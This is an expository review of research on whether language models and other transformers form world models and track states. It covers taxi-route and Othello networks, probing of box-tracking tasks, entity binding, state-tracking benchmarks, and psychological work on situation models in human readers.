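Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each training text gave a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW". The texts did not include the map itself, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

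| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but it recovered poorly from detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal turns, the share of valid rides fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still completed 74% of its rides validly when the researchers replaced 75% of its turns at random.

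The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, adding a street wherever a route needed one that doesn't exist. The map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Random errors could have produced some of this, so the researchers took correct routes and added errors at the same rate as the network made them. The map they drew from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

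Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and disagreed. They found a direction in the activations for each intersection and could reliably identify nearly all intersections. To look for streets, they inserted the direction for one intersection, fed in a turn and checked which other intersection's direction grew most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. The network also contains a kind of compass that points to the destination. When they deleted it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

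Beckmann and colleagues then repeated the compression test on 146 pairs of routes. The network failed on 94 of them, yet in every pair the researchers could read the correct shared intersection from its activations after both routes. The failures came later, during the continuations. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions. On long rides, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for a different one can become stronger and lead to an illegal turn. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented many of these errors. When the researchers kept the initial routes but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the activations still showed the right intersection at the start of the continuation.

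So the network has a fairly accurate map but sometimes fails to track its position on it. Strange routes are therefore weaker evidence of a strange map, though the network's directions are unreliable either way. This explanation may not apply to the networks trained on shortest routes, which did much worse on both compression and detours.

The training objective also affects compression. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a network trained with a different objective had a compression score of 0.71 on the taxi rides. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that learning to predict several tokens at once also improved compression.

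### Random moves and good moves

The training data made an even larger difference in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested the original Othello-GPT and the version trained on championship games:

| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

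The network with nearly perfect scores is the one Karvonen's group described as a bag of heuristics. Many local rules can evidently combine into a record of the board that behaves almost exactly like a real one, at least in games of ordinary size.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, argue that expert games can mislead a network because the moves played don't show whether other moves are illegal or merely bad. They trained 24 chess networks on either random games or games played by humans and computers. In ordinary games, the networks trained on the most data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. But an opponent that chose its own legal moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible forced errors from every network. It succeeded 97.2% of the time against a network trained on ten million random games. A network trained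 on 16 million human games seemed more robust, with errors in just under 40% of games, but this rose to 86.4% when the games began with 60 random moves.

Linear probes still read the board well in many of these failures. In one experiment, the opponent chose moves to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. For the network trained on ten million random games, about 86% of the network's illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe read, so that board was accurate enough to rule them out. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board read by the probe plays no causal role in most of their networks. This conflicts with Karvonen's experiments, in which deleting a piece from a chess network's internal representation of the board changed its moves. But Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the final layer, and earlier layers may already have used the board.

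Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, found a similar gap in a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, a 2024 model with nine billion weights, to write plans in two simple worlds, one where it stacked blocks and one where it delivered packages by plane. Some copies trained on efficient plans, others on random sequences of valid actions, and a third group on random sequences that never returned to an earlier state. Almost all of the copies' plans for new problems of familiar size were valid.

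Probes of every copy's middle and later layers distinguished valid next actions from invalid ones almost perfectly. They were less accurate on the state itself, always detecting whether the robot's hand was empty but often not which block was on which. Emami and colleagues also found that, in the blocks world, a copy gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one 80% of the time after training on ordinary random sequences, 36% after random sequences without repeats, and 9% after efficient plans. A copy trained on efficient plans could therefore represent which actions were valid while giving most of them almost no probability, since an efficient planner would never choose them.

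The ranking reversed on larger problems. With six blocks instead of three to five, the copies trained on ordinary random sequences never reached the goal. Those trained without repeats reached it 53% of the time, and those trained on efficient plans 59%. The probes for valid actions remained accurate, so encoding which actions are allowed was not enough for planning. Emami and colleagues didn't test whether the models use the representations that the probes found.

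### Planets and forces

A scientist with a good model of the world can use it to answer a new kind of question from little data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks do the same. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted the next position almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions.

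According to Newton, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the formula that best matched the network's answers was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Each of five samples gave a different formula. A simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

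Vafa and colleagues also tested a version of the counter game with five squares. They randomly labelled each square 0 or 1 and trained the network on 100 labelled histories. A network that treats histories according to where they end should give the same label to any two that end on the same square. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating such histories alike and 0.68 for distinguishing histories that end on different squares. In Othello, the scores were 0.70 and 0.62. The Othello network was especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves, as if it had kept only the information needed for the next prediction.

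Another experiment in the same study is more favourable. When the networks were trained to predict which colour had more discs, the transformer already trained on Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that wasn't. Training on moves had produced information about the board that the transformer could reuse.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original orbit network had trouble representing space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, which makes distances and forces hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as numbers and added noise during training to make the transformer more stable.

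The new network's representations depended on how many earlier positions it could see. When it saw 100, linear probes could read the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less precisely (about 0.9). When it saw only two, the probes could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the shape less precisely. Liu and colleagues call the first a Keplerian model and the second a Newtonian one. The Keplerian version made better long-range predictions, so it had a coherent model of the orbit, though not the one the researchers had looked for.

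The Newtonian result is less surprising than it sounds. If the time between observations, Δt, is short, the acceleration due to gravity is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

A network that accurately predicts a third position from only two has already done most of the calculation needed to find the force. The result shows that a transformer can represent the force, but not that it would apply Newton's law to a new problem.

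### Puzzles and board positions in general-purpose models

All the networks above except Gemma were trained on narrow data. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on puzzles about three people in three seats. "Person A is sitting in seat 2" and "Person B is two seats away from Person C" leave the same two arrangements possible, B A C and C A B. A model that represents both statements correctly should therefore accept "Person B is sitting in seat 1" after either one.

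When the statements left only one arrangement, GPT-4 found it every time, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Qwen 1.5 110B had the highest compression score, 0.53, although according to the study's text every model scored below 0.40.

The two results for GPT-4 are compatible because they concern different puzzles. Finding a fully determined arrangement doesn't require keeping track of several possibilities, but the compression test does. The score of 0.21 also overstates how inconsistent GPT-4 was. Each test compared its judgements of five further statements, and a single disagreement counted as a failure. If disagreements were independent, its judgements matched on about 73% of individual statements, since 0.73⁵ is about 0.21. That is still poor for a puzzle with only six possible seating arrangements.

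Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, applied a similar idea to chess. They gave GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 human games, cut off after between 5 and 50 moves, and asked it to write out the final position. To score each answer, they generated sequences of four legal moves from the model's board and checked whether these were legal on the real one. Counting correct squares would have been misleading, because a board without a king could be more than 98% correct but make no sense in the game. The average score fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. Random boards scored below 0.001 after five moves. Harang and colleagues note that the wording of the prompt can strongly affect the result, and that a model may fail to write out a position it has tracked.

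Vafa and colleagues' 2025 study included a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path with ten values of the force and had to fill in the other 440. Most predictions were poor, and none of the models' answers led to Newton's law. The models weren't told that the values were forces, so they had to recognise this as well as apply the law.

None of these studies tested a general-purpose model released in 2026. GPT-4 was released in 2023, GPT-4o in 2024, and the three models in the orbit test in 2025. Current models are much better at mathematics and long chains of reasoning. The older models' scores are evidence that a model can solve a problem without tracking its state consistently, but we can't tell from them how often current models do this.

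### What incoherence would mean for meaning

The seating puzzles bear directly on Li and colleagues' claim that language models represent meaning in the sense of dynamic semantics. In these puzzles, the set of arrangements still possible is an information state. If two texts produce the same information state, a reader should treat later sentences the same way after both. GPT-4 often didn't, so its responses depended on how the text had described the situation. For this kind of text, that counts against the claim that GPT-4 represented the text's meaning, even in Li and colleagues' narrow sense.

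Mitchell thinks humans probably solve problems with a mixture of abstract models and heuristics, so it would be unreasonable to require perfect coherence of language models. But Mitchell suspects that limits on memory and energy force people to form more general models, while a large network can store enormous numbers of specific rules. On this view, a few errors matter less than whether a system can adapt to something new. Mitchell concluded in 2025 that there wasn't yet strong evidence that language models have abstract world models.

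On a theory that ties meaning to conceptual roles, incoherence is a matter of degree. A model that accepts the right consequences of "Person A is sitting in seat 2" but misses some consequences of an equivalent description has part of each description's role. Bender and Koller could instead cite these failures as support for their prediction that a sensitive test would expose a system trained only on form.

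Comparisons between networks make it less likely that the incoherence comes from training on form alone. Two Othello networks were trained only on lists of moves, one from championship games and the other from random games, but one network failed the compression test completely and the other almost passed. Changing the training objective improved the taxi networks, even though their only information about streets still came from the same kind of directions. If training on form alone caused the incoherence, these changes should not have helped.

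## Whether language models update a state as the text unfolds

According to dynamic semantics, a reader who accepts "Anna takes the key" already has a record of an empty chest, whether or not anyone asks about it. A language model might give the same answers without such a record, by storing information about each sentence and working out what the chest contains only when the next word depends on it. Researchers can rarely tell which a model does from its answers alone, so they have looked inside models processing texts about boxes.

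### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster designed the task in 2023 to avoid the shortcuts in the beaker texts. A text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations, which put objects into a box, take them out or move them to another box. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". Here is a shortened example with three boxes:

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
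| Opening description | key | hat, cup | coin |
| Put the spoon into Box 1 | key, spoon | hat, cup | coin |
| Move the hat from Box 2 to Box 1 | key, spoon, hat | cup | coin |
| Remove the key from Box 1 | spoon, hat | cup | coin |

The model is given only the sentences, and the correct completion is "the spoon and the hat". An answer counts only if it names every object in the box and nothing else. No single sentence reveals the answer, unlike in the earlier test, where "drain the fourth beaker" did.

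Nothing happens to Box 3, so a model can get it right by copying the opening description, as with the unchanged beakers. Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy separately for each number of operations that affected the box. Kim and colleagues later published scores for two related models that illustrate the problem with a single overall figure:

| Model | All boxes | Boxes no operation affected | Boxes an operation affected |
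|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 28.7% | 97.9% | 4.3% |
| The same model with extra training on arithmetic | 27.6% | 89.3% | 5.9% |

The extra training lowered the overall score while slightly improving the only part that requires tracking.

In the 2023 study, GPT-3 mostly repeated the opening description, but GPT-3.5 still named a box's exact contents in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on that box. Its accuracy fell only a little when the examples in the prompt used different objects and wording from the test, so it wasn't just filling in a sentence pattern from the examples.

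The GPT-3.5 models were trained on large amounts of program code as well as text, and the GPT-3 models mainly on text. One GPT-3.5 model trained without human feedback also did better than GPT-3, which suggested that code made the difference. Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 by comparing models with versions trained further on code. Code Llama, trained on 500 billion extra tokens, clearly outperformed Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion weights, but only slightly at 7 billion. DeepSeek-Coder, trained on 2 trillion extra tokens, showed a clear gain at 7 billion. Extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit.

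A likely reason is that continuing a program correctly requires knowing the current values of its variables. However, none of the comparisons included a model trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text, so some of the gain may have come from additional training alone. Because code is also form in Bender and Koller's sense, the finding is about which texts teach a model to track things and does not address whether text can teach this at all.

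Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, found that much smaller models can follow short stories about someone tidying a room. They compared the probabilities a model gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation, so guessing would score 50%. The Pythia models' accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million weights to 89.6% at 12 billion, and reached the level of human readers at 410 million. These models were also trained on some code, so the study can't show whether tracking is possible without it.

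The stories also included an easier question about where an object is. The answer is in a single sentence, the one describing the object's last move, whereas the contents of a box may depend on every sentence that mentions the box.

### Tags that connect a thing to its box

To answer either question, a model has to connect each object with the right box, which researchers call binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. When the question is which city Bob lives in, the model must not answer "Paris". They found that it proceeds roughly as follows:

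1. It gives each pair a tag, in effect "first pair" or "second pair". The tag is a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the names in the pair.
2. It adds the first tag to the activations at both "Alice" and "France", and the second to those at both "Bob" and "Thailand".
3. When the question names Bob, it finds the country whose tag matches Bob's and answers with that country's capital.

The activations at "France" are then approximately a sum, one part for the country and one for the tag:

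activations at "France" = France + first tag

If this is right, researchers can swap the tags without changing the countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many texts, then added it to the activations of the first country and subtracted it from those of the second. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B, a model with about 30 billion weights, still gave the answer that matched the text.

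| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| The people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets restores the original pairs, so the answers become correct again. Using random vectors instead of the tag differences left accuracy at 97% or above.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model uses such tags to produce an answer. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is then asked what one of them believes a container holds. The activations at each drink's name contain the drink and an address recording whether it came first or second. At the end of the question, the model forms a pointer, such as "second drink". Attention matches the pointer to the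 address and copies the drink from there, a process Prakash and colleagues call a lookback.

Their most informative experiment used two stories. In the first, beer was the first drink and coffee the second, and the correct answer was "coffee". In the second, the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at the end of the second story into the same place in the first. When they did this after layer 56 of Llama-3-70B, the model answered "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At those layers, the copied activations evidently contained only a pointer to the first drink, which in the first story was beer.

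Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model uses this arrangement because it processes the story before it receives the question. It can store addresses next to facts that may be useful later, rather than work out the answer to every possible question in advance.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights, reports that tags based on order work well for items near the beginning or end of a text but become unreliable in the middle. The models also use two more precise signals, one based on the word that the answer belongs with and one that points directly to the answer.

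In all these texts, every object stays in its first location. A tag made when the text introduces the hat can't by itself show that someone later moved the hat.

### Assembling the contents when the question arrives

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when the contents of the boxes change. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion weights, on texts from the boxes task.

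They fitted linear probes to the activations at the last word before the answer, the final "the" in "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, held each of 100 objects. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the sentence. The table counts only objects that the text mentions.

| What the probes had to find | Best accuracy | Chance |
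|---|---|---|
| The box that each object is in | Below 0.3 | About 0.12 |
| Whether each object is in the box just named | Nearly 0.9 | About 0.5 |

Probes could also detect which objects the text had mentioned, so the activations contained information about the other boxes' objects, but it wasn't organised by box. The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts once the text names a box, rather than building a record of all the boxes as the text proceeds.

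The figure of 0.9 makes the second set of probes look better than they are. Most of the objects in a text are in other boxes, so a probe that always answered "no" would also score well above 0.5. The probes found 63% of the objects in the named box, and 57% of the objects they reported were actually there. Still, the contents were much easier to read after the question than earlier in the text. When Tang and colleagues probed for a box's current contents at the box number in each operation, the probes found 29% of the objects, and 13% of those they reported were correct.

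A running record could still exist in a form that linear probes miss, or be spread over many words.

The researchers also considered whether the model applies the operations one by one in successive layers after the question arrives. If so, an early layer in the example above would contain "key", a later one "key, spoon" and so on, and probes for the earlier contents would work best in the earlier layers. But the earlier and final contents became readable at about the same depth, which suggests that the model combines the operations in parallel.

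This test used only texts that the model had answered correctly, of which there were few. Without examples in the prompt, CodeLlama-13B named the full contents of a non-empty box 12.6% of the time after one operation and 2.4% after seven. Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.8% and 26.4% when empty boxes were included. With two examples, it scored 91.3% and 57.3%, but the probing experiments didn't include examples. The results therefore come from conditions in which the models usually failed, and a model that solves the task reliably may work differently.

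### A removal tag that ignores the box

The model handles a sentence that puts an object into a box much like the opening description. It binds the object to the box number and looks up the object later. Removing an object is harder, because the removal sentence can't change the activations at the earlier sentence that put the object there.

Tang and colleagues found that the model tags the object in the removal sentence, which later lowers that object's rank among possible answers, even when the question is about a different box. Probes could read the removal from the activations at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing the tag at the object's name made the model include the removed object in its answer again, but erasing it at the box number made no difference. So the tag that affects the answer marks the object as removed without specifying which box it was removed from.

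The original task couldn't expose this flaw because each object was in only one box, so removing an object from the whole world gave the same answer as removing it from its box. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would wrongly leave out an object in three other kinds of text, and tested 300 examples of each. They also tried to repair the errors by erasing the tag in a single layer.

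| Text | Object wrongly left out, 13B | Object wrongly left out, 70B | Errors repaired, 13B | Errors repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0. The question is about Box 3. | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and someone removes the one in Box 0. The question is about Box 3. | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
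| Someone removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. The question is about Box 0. | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The repair rates are for whichever layer worked best, so they are somewhat optimistic.

The text about the pills is the clearest test. In the text about the hat, a cooperative reader might assume that the writer mixed up the box numbers and meant to remove the hat from Box 3. A similar assumption wouldn't explain why a model lost track of the second pill. In the text about the peach, the model also has to follow the order of the two operations, which it can't learn from erasing a tag. The larger model got almost all of these right, so its answers can't depend only on a tag that permanently suppresses an object. Its 50% repair rate is based on only a handful of errors.

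### Models that combine moves layer by layer

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found a different method in models trained to follow rearrangements of objects. They trained the models on a million sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the beaker study.

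Suppose three cups stand in the order X Y Z. Move A swaps the first two cups, and move B swaps the last two. Someone who follows the sequence A B A B one move at a time gets Y X Z, then Y Z X, Z Y X and finally Z X Y. They could instead combine the moves first, since A followed by B moves the first cup to the end of the row. Doing this twice gives Y Z X and then Z X Y, so they reach the same final order without working out the order after three moves.

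The trained models used the second approach. An early layer combines neighbouring moves in pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and so on. After l layers of this, the activations at a given move represent the combined effect of up to 2ˡ moves, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves. In support of this, linear probes could read the correct order for sequences that roughly doubled in length from layer to layer. When the researchers copied activations from one sequence into another, the part of the text that still mattered shrank in the same pattern. They found no sign that the models simulated the moves one at a time.

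Some of the models first computed whether the number of exchanges was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combined moves to identify the correct order among those remaining. These models generally did worse on sequences longer than those in training. The order of the training examples alone could determine which method a model learned.

These models build up their answer across layers, but most of the intermediate results are ways of turning one order of cups into another, not states. This is closer to dynamic semantics than a running list of positions would be, because dynamic semantics also treats a longer text as a combination of the changes its sentences make.

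However, the training gave the models the correct order after every move, whereas a language model has to learn to track states without being shown them. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same method for situations described in ordinary language. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models did not need this method because each operation names the object it affects. After "remove the key", a model can later look for "key". An instruction to swap the first two cups applies to whichever cups are there, so it gives the model no name to look up.

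Kim and Schuster had included such an operation in one version of their task. It moved the contents of one box to another without naming them. GPT-3.5 did better than a random baseline at first, but its advantage shrank quickly as the number of operations grew. Tang and colleagues didn't examine this version. Probing a model that solves it would be a good test, because finding the object's name in the text is no longer enough to get the answer.

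### Looking things up and representing a situation

Someone who agrees with Bender and Koller can describe all of this as retrieval over form. The model attaches tags to words, matches one occurrence of "Box 1" with another and copies the nearby names. Even removal looks like a word association, since naming an object after "remove" makes it a less likely answer whichever box it was in. On this reading, no part of the model corresponds to the seven boxes and their contents.

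But there is nothing wrong in principle with working out a fact only when it is needed. A bank could store every deposit and withdrawal and calculate a customer's balance only on request. As long as the calculation is right, the bank would still have a record of how much money the customer has. The error with the pills would be just as serious in a model that updated all seven boxes after every sentence.

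A better criterion, suggested by the compression test, is whether two texts that leave the boxes in the same state lead to the same answers. A text in which someone removes a pill from Box 0 and one that never puts a pill there can leave all the boxes with the same contents. After the removal, CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the pill from its answer about Box 3 more than half the time, so for these texts it didn't represent the situation correctly even on demand. Llama-3.1-70B made the error about half as often, which is still far from reliable.

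This criterion also helps explain the difference from Othello-GPT. That network keeps a record of the whole board after every move, and its next prediction can depend on any of the 64 squares. Most words in a story don't depend on what is in Box 5, so keeping that information ready helps a model much less when it predicts ordinary text.

### Written reasoning and the models of 2026

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In the boxes task, such a model can list the contents of each box after every operation, and each list becomes part of its input. It then only has to change "Box 1: key, spoon, hat" to "Box 1: spoon, hat" to record the removal of the key. Without the lists, it has to combine the opening description and three operations in one pass through its layers.

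Tang and colleagues' probes suggest another reason why writing out the steps helps. In CodeLlama-13B, the signal linking an operation to its box number weakened as the number of operations grew. Written steps keep each update close to the list it changes. They also give the model, in the text, the running state that the probes failed to find in its activations.

Writing the steps down doesn't guarantee that they are right. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that reasoned in writing about people's positions in a line. The weaker models failed to update the positions coherently after two people swapped places. They did better when each update gave a number they could use to calculate the new position.

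*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) tested four recent models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its benchmark, StateBench, has problems at four levels of difficulty. Each problem describes a series of changes to variables, and the model must give their final values.

| Type of change | Example | Result for the four models |
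|---|---|---|
| A variable gets one value and keeps it | x = 4 | Strong |
| A variable gets a new value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Strong |
| The new value depends on the old one | x = x + 5 | Fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |
| Two variables exchange values | x and y swap | Fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |

The standard boxes task resembles the second level, because each operation names an object and gives its new place. The task can be as hard as the fourth level when operations move a box's contents without naming them. For example, if Box 3 is empty, moving the contents of Box 1 to Box 3, then those of Box 2 to Box 1, then those of Box 3 to Box 2 swaps the contents of Boxes 1 and 2. The models of 2026 are therefore good at tracking changes they can look up by name, but they lose track in very long texts when each change depends on the result of the last.

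Part of the difficulty may come from the transformer design. The study also trained small networks from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 changes. Even at those lengths, transformers never fully learned the exchanges, which are the changes that most require updating a state. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that carries a table of numbers from token to token and revises it at each one, did learn them, and its best version handled sequences about ten times as long as those in training.

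StateBench scores only the answers of the four large models, so its results don't show whether they keep a running state in their activations or only in their written reasoning. Its hardest texts are also far longer than any story about boxes, so a model could lose track after 10,000 tokens of exchanges and still easily follow Anna, the chest and the key.

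## Situation models in human readers as a standard of comparison

Few people could follow 10,000 tokens of variables exchanging values without pen and paper. Drożdż and Heilbron argue that the boxes task is also closer to running a program than to reading, and that people would need notes and extra time to solve it. A model may therefore fail such a test without lacking any ability that an ordinary reader has. To judge this, researchers need to know what readers keep track of. Psychologists have studied the question since the early 1970s, mostly by measuring what people misremember and how quickly they respond. They use the term "situation model" for a reader's mental representation of what a text describes, as opposed to its wording.

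### Wording, propositions and situations

Until the early 1980s, many cognitive psychologists thought that understanding a text meant building a mental representation of the text itself. As Zwaan and Radvansky explain in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (1998), two books published in 1983 changed this. In one, Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch distinguished three levels at which readers represent a text:

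- The *surface form* is the exact words and their grammar.
- The *text base* is the set of propositions that the text expresses. "Anna takes the key" and "It is Anna who takes the key" differ in wording but express the same proposition, take(Anna, key).
- The *situation model* represents the events and things described. If the key was the only thing in the chest, the situation model now includes an empty chest, although no sentence mentions one.

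The other book was by Philip Johnson-Laird, who called such representations mental models. According to him, a mental model of a football game would include the order of events, where they happen, what causes them, and what the players intend, all within the laws of physics and the rules of the game. In both books, readers build a representation of the text as well as one of the situation it describes.

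A situation model is a reader's representation of one particular situation, such as a specific lunch at a specific restaurant. General knowledge of how restaurant visits usually go is a schema. The TextWorld experiments had trouble separating the two, because a program could get most facts right with something like a schema, without using information about the particular game.

Linking each sentence to the one before it isn't enough to produce a situation model either. Zwaan and Radvansky reproduce a passage about a Danish fishmonger called Anders, who gets into a fight, has a cousin in prison, is twice the cousin's age, once lived in Italy, and has a wife who lost her bathing cap and double-parked her car. Every sentence connects to the previous one, but together they don't describe a single situation.

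### Turtles on a log

The best-known early experiment is by Bransford, Barclay and Franks (1972), in *Sentence memory*. People listened to sentences and later had to say whether they had heard certain test sentences before. Some of the test sentences differed from the originals by one word:

| Sentence heard | Changed ending in the test | Same situation? | People wrongly recognised it |
|---|---|---|---|
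| Three turtles rest on a log and a fish swims beneath them | "beneath it" | Yes | Often |
| Three turtles rest beside a log and a fish swims beneath them | "beneath it" | No | Rarely |

Both rows make the same change in wording, from "them" to "it", and in propositions, from beneath(fish, turtles) to beneath(fish, log). They differ in layout, since a fish beneath turtles on a log is also beneath the log, but a fish beneath turtles next to a log need not be. People who confused the first pair of sentences apparently remembered the scene better than the sentence.

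The result has been hard to repeat. Jahn (2004) reproduced it only when the materials indicated that the spatial relation mattered for what caused what; people then represented the layout without being told to. Rachev did not find Bransford and colleagues' effect in a 2025 Bulgarian replication, though a public record of replications lists the outcome as uninformative, not as a failure. Readers can evidently build a spatial model from a single sentence, but they don't always.

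### Objects carried along or left behind

In *Mental models contribute to foregrounding during text comprehension*, Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem (1987) tested whether readers update such a model. In one of their stories, John either puts on or takes off his sweatshirt before going jogging. The following sentences refer to John only by pronouns and don't mention the sweatshirt. Two sentences later, the word "sweatshirt" appeared, and readers had to decide whether it had occurred in the story. They responded faster if John had put it on. In another experiment, a later sentence that referred back to the sweatshirt also took less time to read in that version.

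Both versions had equivalent propositions and the same number of words between the two mentions. The sweatshirt seems to have stayed available because John still had it with him, a fact the later sentences never stated.

But a sceptic about language models could explain this the way Kim and Schuster explained the beaker results. Perhaps "took off" makes the next noun less available, as "drain" may have marked a beaker and as the removal tag in CodeLlama-13B marked an object. Another series of experiments that Zwaan and Radvansky review is harder to explain this way. People memorised a map of a building and the objects in each room, then read about someone walking through it. At intervals, the researchers showed them two object names and asked whether the objects were in the same room. People answered fastest about objects in the character's current room, and more slowly about objects in the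 room the character had just left. When the character stood in the reception room but was thinking about the library, people responded faster to objects in the library. The stories did not have to mention the objects, so readers must have combined the text with the map.

### Five dimensions of a situation

Zwaan and Radvansky identify five dimensions that readers could track: time, space, causation, motivation, and the people and objects involved. In their account, a reader represents each new event and connects it to the earlier ones along these dimensions. Zwaan (2015), in *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension*, states the simplest version, in which all five count equally and their effects add up:

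overlap = time + space + causation + motivation + entity

Each term is 1 if the new event shares that dimension with what the reader has in mind, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a reader knows that Anna has taken the key because she wants to leave the room. "She unlocks the door with it" scores 5. "A year later, in another country, she bought a hat" scores 1, because the two events share only Anna. The theory predicts that the second sentence takes longer to read and that readers connect it more weakly to the story in memory. Zwaan reports that several experiments support both predictions.

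Readers don't track all five dimensions equally reliably. A lot of evidence shows that they follow causes without being asked. In one experiment, people read that Mark either poured a bucket of water on a bonfire or placed the bucket next to it, and then that the fire went out. They answered "Does water extinguish fire?" faster after the first version, as if they had already used that fact to connect the two sentences. In their 1998 review, Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that readers track space spontaneously, although they can when asked. Jahn's later results suggest that readers do represent locations that matter to the story.

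This complicates the comparison with language models, because tests that use beakers, boxes and game boards mostly measure whether a model tracks where things are. If people often ignore locations unless they matter, these tests require models to constantly track the dimension that human readers track least reliably. The tests hardly cover causes and goals, which do more to connect the events of a story.

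CodeLlama-13B assembles a box's contents only when the text names the box, and Zwaan and Radvansky don't think human readers keep the whole situation active either. In their account, a reader holds the current event in short-term memory, along with a few cues for retrieving earlier parts of the story from long-term memory. For example, someone who reads that Betty wants to buy her mother a present keeps a cue to that goal until Betty has bought one. These cues resemble the pointers and addresses that Prakash and colleagues found in Llama, so looking things up on demand doesn't by itself show that a language model lacks a situation model. However, readers slow down at a sentence that doesn't fit the story, so they must integrate at least some of it as they go.

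### Four criteria for a language model

The experiments on readers suggest four things to look for in a language model:

| Criterion | Evidence in people | How a model could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring unstated facts | They take the fish to be beneath the log | It uses only facts that a sentence states |
| Updating | The sweatshirt stays available while John wears it | It keeps relying on a state that has changed |
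| Independence from wording | They confuse sentences that describe the same layout | Its expectations depend on how the text described the situation |
| Cost of complexity | They slow down or make errors as situations multiply | Its errors depend only on the length of the text |

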